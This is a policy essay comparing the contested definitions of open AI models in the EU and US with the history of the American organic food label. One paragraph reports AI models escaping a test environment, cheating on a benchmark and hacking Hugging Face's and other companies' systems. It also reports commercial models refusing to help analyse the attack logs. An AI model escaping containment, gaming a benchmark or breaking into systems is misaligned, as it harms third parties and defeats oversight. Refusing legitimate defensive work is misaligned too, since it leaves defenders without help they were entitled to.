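These surveys are good evidence that developers call models "open" that fall well short of it, and that journalists repeat the label. They are much weaker evidence of motive. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that many providers "seek to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny" by withholding information about data. That may be true, but the AI Act's exemption doesn't explain the secrecy well, because closed developers don't have to publish their data either, and open ones must still publish a summary of their training content.

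The label is also older than the exemption. The European Open Source AI Index's *News overview* reports that Google marketed its language model BERT as open source in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the Act. Meta was calling Llama 2 open source while Parliament's draft still denied foundation models the exemption. Proton had little to gain legally from calling Lumo open source, since the Act's transparency rules for chatbots apply to open source systems too.

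Two companies loosened their licences after the Commission published its test in July 2025, as we would expect if companies wanted the exemption. Mistral moved from the research-only terms of Large 2 to Apache 2.0 for Large 3 five months later, and Google moved Gemma to the same licence in April 2026. But competition from other freely licensed models could explain both changes just as well, and Mistral had already used Apache 2.0 for its first model in 2023. For companies of this size, slightly less paperwork would be a weak reason to give up control of a flagship model.

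Meta, by contrast, included a clause shutting EU users out of Llama 4, which Toscano suggests was possibly a response to new regulations. If so, European law gave Meta a reason to exclude Europeans, and the exemption wasn't enough to change its mind. Meta also kept commercial restrictions on Muse Spark Open, more than a year after the Commission published its test.

Reputation explains more of this behaviour. Dingemanse reports that the index's criticism had earlier led Mistral to replace "open source" with the more precise "open weights". The change made no legal difference under the Commission's test. The best evidence of a legal motive would be a company's explanation to the AI Office of why its model qualifies, but none is known to have been released.

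## American exemptions for models with downloadable weights

American policy depends little on licences. Under a framework that the Trump administration completed in August 2026, a model is reportedly exempt from federal safety review if its weights can be downloaded, whatever else the developer withholds. Llama 4 would presumably qualify, although its licence fails the European Commission's test.

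### Weights in American policy, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, preserved in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treated powerful models with "widely available" weights as a separate category and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study their risks and benefits. The order gave them no exemptions, and developers of the largest models had to report their safety tests to the government whether or not they planned to publish the weights. In July 2024 the department found no immediate need to restrict open models, Fortune (2024) reported. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

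The first real exemption came in an export rule that the Commerce Department issued a week before Biden left office. Companies would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models because American export law generally does not control information that is already public. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because there was little point in guarding their weights when a foreign buyer could download a better model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

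Two months later the administration took a clearer position in its AI Action Plan. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the plan supports open-source AI while removing regulation elsewhere. The law firm Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* reports that the plan described open models as vital for innovation, academic research and secure adoption of AI. The plan is a policy statement and exempts nobody, but it shows that the White House favoured open weights a year before the events of summer 2026.

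### The order of 2 June 2026

The current review comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It is a reduced version of an order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump rejected the earlier draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns.

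The order concentrates on hacking. Officials develop classified benchmarks of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who use it early to strengthen their defences. The order forbids using this section to create a mandatory licence.

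The order does not mention open weights. Under the order alone, a downloadable model that crosses the NSA's threshold is a covered frontier model like any other, so officials must have added the exemption later, when they wrote the framework to implement it.

The exemption matters even though the review is voluntary. According to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report, industry executives said that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards. They had recent examples. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June by subjecting them to export controls, and let them return after the company had worked with officials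 on security. OpenAI delayed its next models while officials finished the framework. For a company selling a new model every few months, a month's delay can cost far more than producing the documentation that the EU's exemption waives.

### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it on X. The signatories describe open-weight models as ones "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure", and compare them to the open source software of the 1980s. They do not ask for open licences or published training data.

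They want four things from policymakers:

- more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- no "premature restrictions" on open models;
- a distinction between unlawful copying of closed models and ordinary distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

The letter does not mention the June order or ask for an exemption from review. It appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reported that the release had prompted policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The letter does not mention China either, but its passage on distillation makes most sense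 as a response to the possible crackdown, since American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models.

More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the longer list of signatories.

| What they mainly sell | Signed at launch | Signed later (examples) | What open weights do for them |
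|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel | Create customers who need their own hardware |
| Business software and cloud services | Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow, Box, CrowdStrike | Amazon, SAP, Databricks | Lower the cost of the models inside their products |
| Models with public weights | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection | Cohere, Nous Research | Restrictions would hit their own releases |
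| Sites, applications and tools built around models | Hugging Face, Perplexity, Replit, Arena, Telnyx | GitHub, Together AI, Ollama | Supply the models they host or build on |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | General Catalyst, ARK Invest | Cut costs for the start-ups they own shares in |
| Mostly closed models | None | Google, OpenAI | Push prices down, though both also publish some weights |
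| Nothing, or very little (non-profits and associations) | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, American Innovators Network | EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation | Support their missions or their members |

The remaining launch signatory, Mariana Minerals, is a mining company.

Nvidia's interest is the easiest to trace. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so a customer who rents a model from their clouds may never use an Nvidia product. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) points out that downloaded models run in company data centres and regional clouds, whose owners have no chips of their own to use instead of Nvidia's. Earlier that year, Huang said that open models produced one in four tokens.

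The later signatures are harder to explain by income. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Signing committed them to very little, because the letter places no obligations on its signatories and nobody had proposed restricting closed models in exchange. They may also have wanted to protect their own open releases, Gemma and gpt-oss.

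Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, since developers cannot revoke or update the weights. Because the argument suits Anthropic's business and the letter suits Nvidia's, neither company's position shows whether it is sincere. Google and Amazon, both large investors in Anthropic, did sign. Neither the Open Source Initiative nor Ai2 is on the August list, which illustrates that supporting open weights is different from supporting open source.

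### What the framework reportedly exempts

The order is public, but little about the framework is on the public record. A White House official told Axios that it "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the White House declined to comment on its contents. Everything known about the exemption comes from people who spoke anonymously after officials briefed companies on 4 August.

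According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. The people who spoke to Ramkumar and to Dahlkamp and colleagues likewise described a review limited to closed models. Three sets of interviews are stronger evidence than one, but the same people may have talked to several reporters.

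Ramkumar reported that the exemption covers open models made by American companies, while SmarterX, a commentary site, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese open models also appear to be exempt. Both reports probably describe the same arrangement, because a voluntary scheme for American developers does not apply to Chinese laboratories. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

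The exemption may also be temporary. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Since the framework is not a regulation and its text is not public, officials could add these models, or drop the idea, without telling the public.

The review is fairly demanding for closed models. Axios reported that developers would have to limit their own employees' access during the 30 days, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most, and thought SpaceX and Meta might fall outside it, presumably because their models were less capable.

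### Who saw the framework, and who wants it published

About a dozen companies attended the briefing on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The legal blog Data Privacy + Security Insider relayed a report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had earlier sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three had jointly submitted edits. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that those companies had not seen the details before the briefing. Both reports could be true if the text changed after the edits.

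Most of the developers that benefit from the exemption were not part of the discussions. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that officials had generally left out smaller and open-source companies, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might withhold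 some parts for security reasons, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

The coalition also argued that secrecy disadvantages open-source laboratories. The framework exempts open models, but a developer cannot rely on an exemption it has not read. Small firms may also miss out on the other half of the scheme, early access for trusted partners, whose selection criteria are unknown. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar point about companies having to work without seeing rules that their largest competitors know. The coalition took no position on whether open models should be exempt.

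Others have tried to obtain the text through freedom of information requests. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed one in August, arguing that the agencies involved cannot claim executive privilege. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce its own request. The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

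The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) called in August for a public framework set out in statute. Such a statute could grow out of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) or another bill. If it exempted open models, its drafters would have to define "open model" publicly, and lobbyists on every side could argue over the wording.

### State laws and the September accord

The best-known state laws sort developers by size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Making a model available for others to copy and modify counts as deploying it, so publishing the weights does not exempt a developer. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2026) summarises New York's RAISE Act, which requires risk assessment plans and reports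 of safety incidents. That law also has no open-weight exemption.

Meta could therefore publish a very large model that federal officials had agreed not to review, and California would still require a safety framework and a transparency report. The federal government may remove that difference. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for Congress instead to turn laws like California's, New York's and Illinois's SB 315 into a federal standard and then override the states. If Congress copied the state definitions unchanged, it would apply duties to large open models that the White House currently leaves alone.

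On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that companies design their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent reviewers.

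The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and all of them except Anthropic had signed the July letter. The commitments apply to the company, so Nvidia and Meta have to hire auditors even though their open models skip the government's review. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until 31 December to hire them, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. None of the reported terms changes the June order's review, so the exemption presumably survives. But an auditor examining Nvidia's controls will have to decide what good practice is for releasing weights that nobody can take back. The January standards could settle that question for open models even if they never use the word "open".

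### Whether open models should skip the review

The July signatories agree with their opponents that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that this does not justify a ban, mainly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and closed models fail too.

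Events in July supported parts of this. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Mitchell reported that Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so the staff used open models on their own machines. Anthropic then confirmed that its models had also hacked into other companies' systems three times.

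The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that defenders need models they control, but weaker evidence that open release is safe. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, so their developer could shut them down. The outcome would have been worse if thousands of people had held copies. In June, the government was able to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, let the company fix them and allow them back, but nobody could do the same with Kimi K3.

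A rough calculation shows why this matters for testing before release. Suppose a review has a probability *q* of finding a dangerous ability that the developer missed, and the ability causes harm *h* for each month that people can use it. If a closed provider would notice and withdraw the model after *m* months, the review prevents about *q* × *h* × *m* of harm. For an open model, *m* is the time until defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the model can exploit. If that takes twelve months and withdrawing a closed model takes one, reviewing the open model prevents twelve times as much harm. The numbers are invented, and a review helps only if the developer acts on it, but reviewing the open model prevents more harm as long as fixing the weaknesses takes longer than withdrawing a closed model.

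The framework already has a capability threshold, so the exemption makes a difference only to open models that are good enough at hacking to be covered. The case for a review is strongest for those models. Defenders of the exemption can reply that *q* is much smaller for open models because they are less capable, and Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August that open models did not yet match the top American ones. But an open model that lags behind would fall below the threshold and need no exemption.

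Two other arguments for the exemption hold up better. First, a small developer cannot tell whether its model crosses a classified threshold. A blanket exemption gives the developer certainty, though it could also ask the government. Second, the security rules, which require limiting staff access and logging every user, suit a company guarding trade secrets but are awkward for a team that works with outside collaborators and is about to publish the model anyway.

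The third argument concerns China. If an equally capable Chinese model is already available for download, delaying an American one by a month protects nobody and gives the market to a competitor. The cancelled export rule used the same reasoning to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one. But this argument only justifies exempting models that add nothing to what people can already download, and the exemption would also cover the first open model to exceed everything else available. The EU, by contrast, gives no open source exemption to models that pose systemic risk.

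The July letter is less relevant to the exemption than the timing suggests. Its arguments are mostly against prohibiting or restricting open models, and a voluntary test lasting up to 30 days doesn't prohibit them. Someone can agree with nearly all of the letter and still want the government to test a powerful open model before its release.

### What a secret definition invites

Unlike the Commission's test, the framework's reported exemption has to rely on a developer's intention to publish the weights, because officials review models before release, when all weights are still private. A company could declare that intention, skip the review, launch the model as a paid service and delay publishing the weights indefinitely. The framework may have a rule against this, but outsiders cannot check, and competitors who suspect a company of doing it cannot cite the wording.

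Other releases are also hard to place:

| Release by an American company | Would it escape review? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Free download, with a licence that bars some companies (Llama 4) | Probably | Whether "open" requires an open licence |
| Weights for approved applicants only (as with Meta's original LLaMA in 2023) | Unclear | How many people must be able to get them |
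| Paid service now, weights promised later | Unclear | Whether an intention counts, and for how long |
| Free smaller model and paid larger one from the same training run | The smaller one, probably | Whether officials review models or whole families |
| A Chinese open model that the company has trained further | Unclear | Whether "made by" refers to the original training |

In the formula for the value of a lobbying campaign, *F* is the expected cost of claiming an exemption falsely. The legal part of that cost is close to zero here, because the review is voluntary and nobody can be fined for avoiding it. A company does risk displeasing the government, which the June export controls showed can be expensive. The boundary will therefore depend less on wording than on relations with officials, which favours companies that attended the 4 August meeting. A start-up in the third row of the table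 would have to guess where the boundary lies, while Meta or Nvidia could ask an official.

Secrecy also makes the rule easier for industry to capture, because a company would only need officials in Washington to interpret an unpublished phrase generously. In Brussels, a company that wanted a looser clause had to get it into guidelines that rivals and members of the European Parliament would read.

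### Influence or agreement

The timing suggests that lobbying may have influenced the framework. The letter appeared on 24 July, and Huang met Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent the following week. The order gave both secretaries' departments a formal part in designing the framework. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies on 27 July to seek regulatory support for open models. Officials finished the framework by 1 August. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, which covered open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The reported clause against restricting released open models is close to what the letter asked for.

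But the administration had favoured open models since at least July 2025, and Sacks, whose objections had reportedly helped stop the May draft, had publicly championed them. Kimi K3 gave officials their own reason to avoid slowing American alternatives. The letter was meant to prevent a crackdown after Kimi K3 and did not ask for an exemption from review. The existence of an exemption is therefore better explained by officials' existing support for open models than by outside influence. Influence is a more plausible explanation for the exemption's breadth, because an administration that simply liked open models could have exempted only small developers, or only models no stronger than those already public, but it reportedly exempted all open models.

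The drafts could settle much of this. The order of 2 June gave officials about two months to write the framework, and they apparently had a version to circulate before that time was up. If that version covered only closed models before 24 July, the letter did not produce the exemption. If the exemption first appeared in the last week of July, the case for influence would be much stronger, and the next question would be what Huang discussed in his meetings. Outsiders are most likely to find out through the freedom of information lawsuit, but a court may let the government withhold the drafts even if it orders the release of the final text.

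## How the organic label was written, loosened and defended

The White House keeps its framework for reviewing AI models private, so outsiders can't see how its definition of an open model developed. The American definition of organic food is much better documented. Congress created the legal category in 1990, and farmers, food companies, officials and judges have argued over its meaning ever since, mostly in public documents.

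A company that meets the definition can put the word "organic" and a government seal on its products and charge more for them. In American shops in 2010, organic spinach cost about 7% more than ordinary spinach, and organic eggs about 82% more. Organic farms must obey the same food safety and pesticide laws as other farms, and the main relief they get is from the fees that other farmers pay into industry advertising funds. The label's value therefore comes almost entirely from what shoppers will pay, and companies that already hold it lose money if the public stops trusting it. An exemption from legal duties, like the one the AI Act gives open source AI, keeps its value even if the public stops trusting the term.

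### A definition that the industry asked for

Before the federal rules, each certifier set its own standards for "organic". The US Department of Agriculture's first draft of those rules, *National Organic Program* (1997), counted 33 private and 11 state certifiers. A company that mixed ingredients from farms with different certifiers had to negotiate agreements between the certifiers. The industry's trade association tried to set up a voluntary national scheme, but its members could not agree on the standards, so it asked Congress for a compulsory one.

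The resulting law is the U.S. Code's *Organic Foods Production Act of 1990* (2015). Its stated purposes are to set national standards, assure consumers that organic products meet a consistent standard, and help interstate trade. They don't mention soil, animals or health, which many organic farmers see as the point of their work. This omission has mattered in court because a judge can find that a rule serves the Act's purposes even if it offends most organic farmers.

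The Act generally forbids synthetic substances in organic food, except those on a National List. *Questions and Answers about the National Organic Program Proposed Rule* (Macher, 1998) gives the example of potassium hydroxide, a synthetic chemical that improves the colour and crispness of pretzels. A bakery may use it in organic pretzels only if it is on the list. To call the pretzels "organic", the bakery must also make at least 95% of the ingredients organic, not counting water and salt. If at least 70% are organic, it can say "made with organic flour" but can't use the government seal.

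The National Organic Standards Board looks after this definition and recommends what goes on the list. The secretary of agriculture appoints its 15 unpaid members, but the Act reserves each seat for a particular kind of person.

| Who fills the seats | Number |
|---|---|
| Organic farmers | 4 |
| Companies that process or handle organic food | 2 |
| A shop that sells organic food | 1 |
| Environmental experts | 3 |
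| Consumer or public interest representatives | 3 |
| A scientist | 1 |
| A certifier | 1 |

People who sell organic food hold seven seats on the board, one short of a majority, and a motion needs two thirds of the votes cast. The secretary may not add a synthetic substance to the list unless the board has recommended it, but on every other subject, including hen houses and greenhouses, the board only gives advice.

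Certifiers, which may be private organisations or state agencies, charge the farms and factories they inspect, so a certifier that rejects too many applicants loses income. To limit this conflict of interest, the Act forbids certifiers to accept anything from a business beyond the prescribed fees, or to sell it advice. The department also banned free advice on overcoming obstacles to certification, because a certifier whose advice proved wrong might hesitate to report the farmer who followed it.

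### The 1997 draft and 275,603 comments

The board had recommended against using genetic engineering, irradiation (treating food with radiation to kill germs) or sewage sludge as fertiliser in organic production. When the department published its draft rules in December 1997, it took no position on any of the three and asked for comments. Macher reported that the department wanted to know whether to permit genetic engineering, prohibit it or decide case by case. The draft's National List also included some synthetic substances that the board had not recommended.

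The draft infuriated organic growers and shoppers. Consumers Union (1998) reminded the department that Congress had passed the Act "primarily as a consumer labeling law". Newspapers attacked the draft in editorials, and 47 members of the House and 31 senators signed letters of concern. In all, 275,603 people wrote in, the largest response to a proposed rule in the department's history.

*The New York Times* accused the department of listening more to large agricultural companies than to organic growers, and *The Washington Post* thought it had defined the word loosely enough for big companies to use it. Neither paper identified a company that had asked for the wording. A White House file from the following spring suggests that some of the pressure came from within the government. According to *USDA's Proposed Organic Rule* (Kagan and Katzen, 1998), a memo by two presidential advisers, the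 department had asked about the three practices because of their possible safety benefits and their consistency with the administration's policy. The White House budget office argued that a ban would mislead shoppers into thinking these techniques were unsafe, when irradiated food might be safer than vegetables grown in manure. The office also suggested a label stating that organic food might be no safer than other food.

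Biotechnology companies had an interest in that policy and may have helped shape it. But the file shows officials protecting a position they already held, which isn't capture in the sense of an industry steering a rule. The file mostly covers the months after the draft came out, so it is weak evidence about who influenced the text.

Dan Glickman, the secretary of agriculture, told the White House that organic farmers saw the draft as a breach of trust. He wanted to promise publicly that food produced with the three practices would not carry the label. Kagan and Katzen recommended that he make such a statement but were still discussing the wording with his office. One budget official complained by email that he couldn't tell "whether we are dealing with Commerce, Science, or Religion".

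The second draft, USDA's *National Organic Program* (2000), banned all three practices. The department still maintained that there was no scientific evidence of unacceptable risk, and gave consumer expectations as its reason for the ban. It also removed every synthetic substance that the board hadn't recommended. The draft received another 40,774 comments, and the final rules took effect in October 2002.

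Public comment worked unusually well here, for two reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The three practices were easy to explain and unpleasant to imagine in food. Organic companies also sided with their customers and could create an alternative to the federal label. While the department was still deciding, Packaging World's *No 'organic' label for some foods* reported that representatives of organic marketers had begun to build their own certification system with stricter standards. A federal label that organic farmers refused to use would have been an embarrassing failure for the department.

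### Harvey v. Veneman and the amendment of 2005

Arthur Harvey grew organic blueberries in Maine and worked as an organic inspector. In the month the rules took effect, he sued the department without a lawyer, arguing that nine provisions were looser than the Act allowed. He lost on every count in the district court, then appealed on seven of them with a lawyer and the support of consumer and environmental groups.

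In January 2005 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine, ruled for Harvey on two counts and clarified a third in *Harvey v. Veneman*. The main issue was a sentence in the Act forbidding companies to "add any synthetic ingredient during the processing" of organic food. The department's rules listed 38 synthetics that processors could use. The department argued that the National List allowed exceptions, but the judges found that the Act permitted synthetic exceptions only for growing food. Under the ruling, the pretzel bakery would have had to give up potassium hydroxide or call its product "made with organic flour", since Harvey had not challenged synthetics in that lower category.

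The judges also struck down a concession to dairy farmers. The Act required farmers to manage a cow organically for a year before selling its milk as organic, but the rules let those converting a whole herd use feed that was only 80% organic for the first nine months. On the remaining count, the court ruled that certifiers could not approve just any non-organic ingredient when an organic version was unavailable. Only the five on the list qualified: cornstarch, gums, kelp, lecithin and pectin.

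To bring the case, Harvey had to show that the rules harmed him. The judges accepted that weaker standards harm a person who buys organic food by degrading what the label stands for. A single shopper could therefore sue the department over the definition.

The ruling frightened food companies. Its critics warned that up to 90% of processed organic products would lose the label. Harvey (2005) doubted the figure in his reply, and added that if so many products really depended on synthetics without natural substitutes, "consumers are being hoodwinked wholesale". *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program* (Fiser, 2007) reports that Americans bought $13.8 billion of organic food in 2005, about 2.5% of all food sales.

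The Organic Trade Association lobbied Congress to reverse the ruling, and in November 2005 Congress did so in an annual spending bill for agriculture. Vina (2005), in *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program*, a legal analysis for Congress, compared each ruling with the matching amendment:

- **Synthetics in processing.** The ban now covered only ingredients "not appearing on the National List", and Congress deleted the clause that had limited exceptions to non-synthetics.
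- **Dairy herds.** Cows in conversion could eat crops from the farm's own land in its third year of organic management, before that land fully qualified.
- **Unavailable ingredients.** The court's ruling stood, but the secretary gained the power to create an emergency procedure that put such ingredients on the list for up to 12 months.

Harvey went back to court, arguing that Congress had legalised synthetic "ingredients" but not "processing aids", which leave little or no trace in the finished food. The First Circuit called this argument "too clever by half" in *Harvey v. Johanns* (2007). The Organic Trade Association and two other trade groups had filed a brief supporting the department.

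This contest over the label looks the most like capture. After losing in court, the industry got the law rewritten within ten months through a spending bill, and the judges noted that no legislative history accompanied the changes. But the amendment mostly restored rules that the department had already put through public comment, and the board still controlled which synthetics could be added to the list. Some of the concessions also helped small producers. The department had defended the dairy exception by arguing that a full year of organic feed would be an "insurmountable economic barrier" for small and medium-sized farms. Harvey's was the better reading of the 1990 text, but the amendment may still have been reasonable policy. The objection to the process is that nobody had to defend that policy in a public hearing.

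### How six votes changed sides in 2013

The Act requires the board to review every substance on the National List within five years. In the first cycles of these "sunset" reviews, a substance stayed on the list only if two thirds of the board voted to keep it. In September 2013 the department reversed this default in a notice that it issued without first asking for public comment. Under USDA (2013), a substance stays unless two thirds of the board vote to remove it.

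With all 15 members voting, two thirds is ten votes. Before the change, six members could remove a substance by refusing to renew it, and the environmental and consumer representatives together have six seats. Afterwards, six members could keep a substance, and the farmers and processors together also have six. The change transferred the blocking minority from one group to the other without altering the board's membership.

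USDA argued that two fifths of the votes should not be enough to remove a substance that businesses were using, when the Act requires two thirds for a decisive vote. It also added a second opportunity for public comment. The voting argument has some force, but any two-thirds rule favors the default outcome. Congress had chosen expiry as the default, and the law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the legislators who wrote the 1990 Act complained to the secretary that the change turned their policy "on its head".

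A coalition led by the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued in 2015 because the department had skipped public comment. A judge let the case proceed the following year, according to Agri-Pulse (2016), but Courthouse News reports that the groups eventually lost.

In November 2016 the board voted ten to three to remove carrageenan, a thickener made from seaweed, which was enough to meet the new threshold. The department renewed it in 2018 anyway, because it disagreed with the board that adequate substitutes were available. The board can block the addition of a new synthetic to the list, but the secretary can keep an existing one even after the board votes to remove it.

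In 2018, Congress loosened the qualifications for the farmers' seats. The U.S. Code (2012) had reserved them for people who own or operate an organic farm, but the current U.S. Code also admits their employees. Congress made the change after an advocacy group had sued over the appointment of company employees to these seats. The change helps a small farmer who can't spare the time but can send a manager. It also allows a large produce company to have a staff member in a seat that Congress had meant for a farmer.

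### Crops grown without soil

Hydroponic growers raise tomatoes, lettuce and berries in water or containers and feed them dissolved nutrients. The board recommended in 2010 that such crops not qualify as organic, but the department never turned the recommendation into a rule. Some certifiers approved hydroponic farms and others refused, although the Act was supposed to end such inconsistency.

In November 2017 the board voted on a ban again. Soil farmers argued that organic farming consists of building fertile soil. Large greenhouse and berry companies replied that their systems used less water and land and already supplied much of the organic produce in shops. The ban failed with seven votes in favor and eight against, three short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

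The Center for Food Safety petitioned the department for a ban and sued when it refused. The group relied on a provision requiring crop farmers to have a plan that fosters soil fertility. The department answered that the provision applies only to farmers who use soil. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Case Law Index National Organic Program*, a federal appeals court in California found in September 2022 that hydroponic crops can meet the Act's requirements.

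Hydroponic companies obtained the organic label from willing certifiers without any official having to loosen a rule. They built a business on it, and by 2017 they could point to the jobs and sales that a ban would destroy. A stricter definition was workable, since the European Union's organic rules require most crops to grow in soil connected to the ground. The American growers who wanted a stricter definition had trouble because they were trying to take the label away from companies that already had it.

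### The animal welfare rule, 2017 to 2023

The organic rules required farmers to give their animals access to the outdoors but set no minimum space for poultry. Some large egg producers met the requirement with roofed porches with concrete floors. On 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office, the US Department of Agriculture published a rule that set minimum space indoors and outdoors and no longer counted such porches as outdoors.

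The new administration postponed the rule several times and withdrew it in March 2018. Large egg producers had opposed the rule, but nearly all the public comments on the proposed withdrawal opposed the withdrawal. According to the plaintiffs' statement in Common Dreams (2018), the department's main reasons were cost and a lack of legal authority over matters such as space for animals. The plaintiffs called the second reason a complete reversal of the department's earlier position and complained that the department had refused to involve the board.

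The complaint about the board failed because the judge found that the secretary had no duty to consult the board before withdrawing the rule, according to Duane Morris' *Court Narrows Lawsuit Challenging Withdrawal of Organic Livestock and Poultry Practices Rule* (2018). The judge also found that officials could consider costs. The rest of the case continued until 2022, when the court sent the withdrawal back to the department. By then the Biden administration had decided to write a new rule, which it published in November 2023. Existing poultry farms have until January 2029 to meet the new outdoor space requirements, the most disputed part of the rule.

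The Organic Trade Association also sued over the withdrawal, in a separate case. It had helped to overturn Harvey's victory in 2005, and now it was fighting for stricter rules against some of the largest egg companies. Both positions served its members' commercial interests. A ban on synthetics would have taken the label away from many of them, and hens on concrete porches threatened the reputation of the label they all shared. But by the time of the withdrawal, 28 years after the Act, there was still no enforceable definition of "outdoors" for a hen, which suggests that a trade association's support is useful but not enough.

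### Organic grain that wasn't

A false claim can be very profitable when buyers can't see the difference between the real product and the fake. Between 2010 and 2017, a Missouri farmer named Randy Constant sold more than $142 million of grain as organic, though most of it was not. He mixed conventional corn and soybeans with organic ones or relabelled them, and many of his customers fed the grain to animals whose meat and eggs also went on sale as organic. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2019.

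Imports were vulnerable too. In 2017 *The Washington Post* traced 36 million pounds of ordinary soybeans shipped from Ukraine through Turkey to California. By the time they arrived they were labeled organic, which raised their value by about $4 million, or 11 cents a pound.

One of Harvey's failed counts had challenged the weak point in such cases, an exemption that let wholesalers and distributors of packaged goods operate without certification. The judges upheld the exemption because a company that never opens a package can't contaminate the food inside. They were thinking about pesticides and cleaning chemicals, but a trader can also change the paperwork on a sealed package.

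After the frauds, Congress ordered the department to narrow the exemptions, and in January 2023 the department issued a broad enforcement rule. Since March 2024, most brokers, traders and importers have needed certification, and every organic shipment from abroad has needed an electronic certificate. Certifiers must inspect at least 5% of their clients each year without warning. They must also check that a company has bought or grown enough organic material to account for what it sells, which grain sellers like Constant would have found hard to show.

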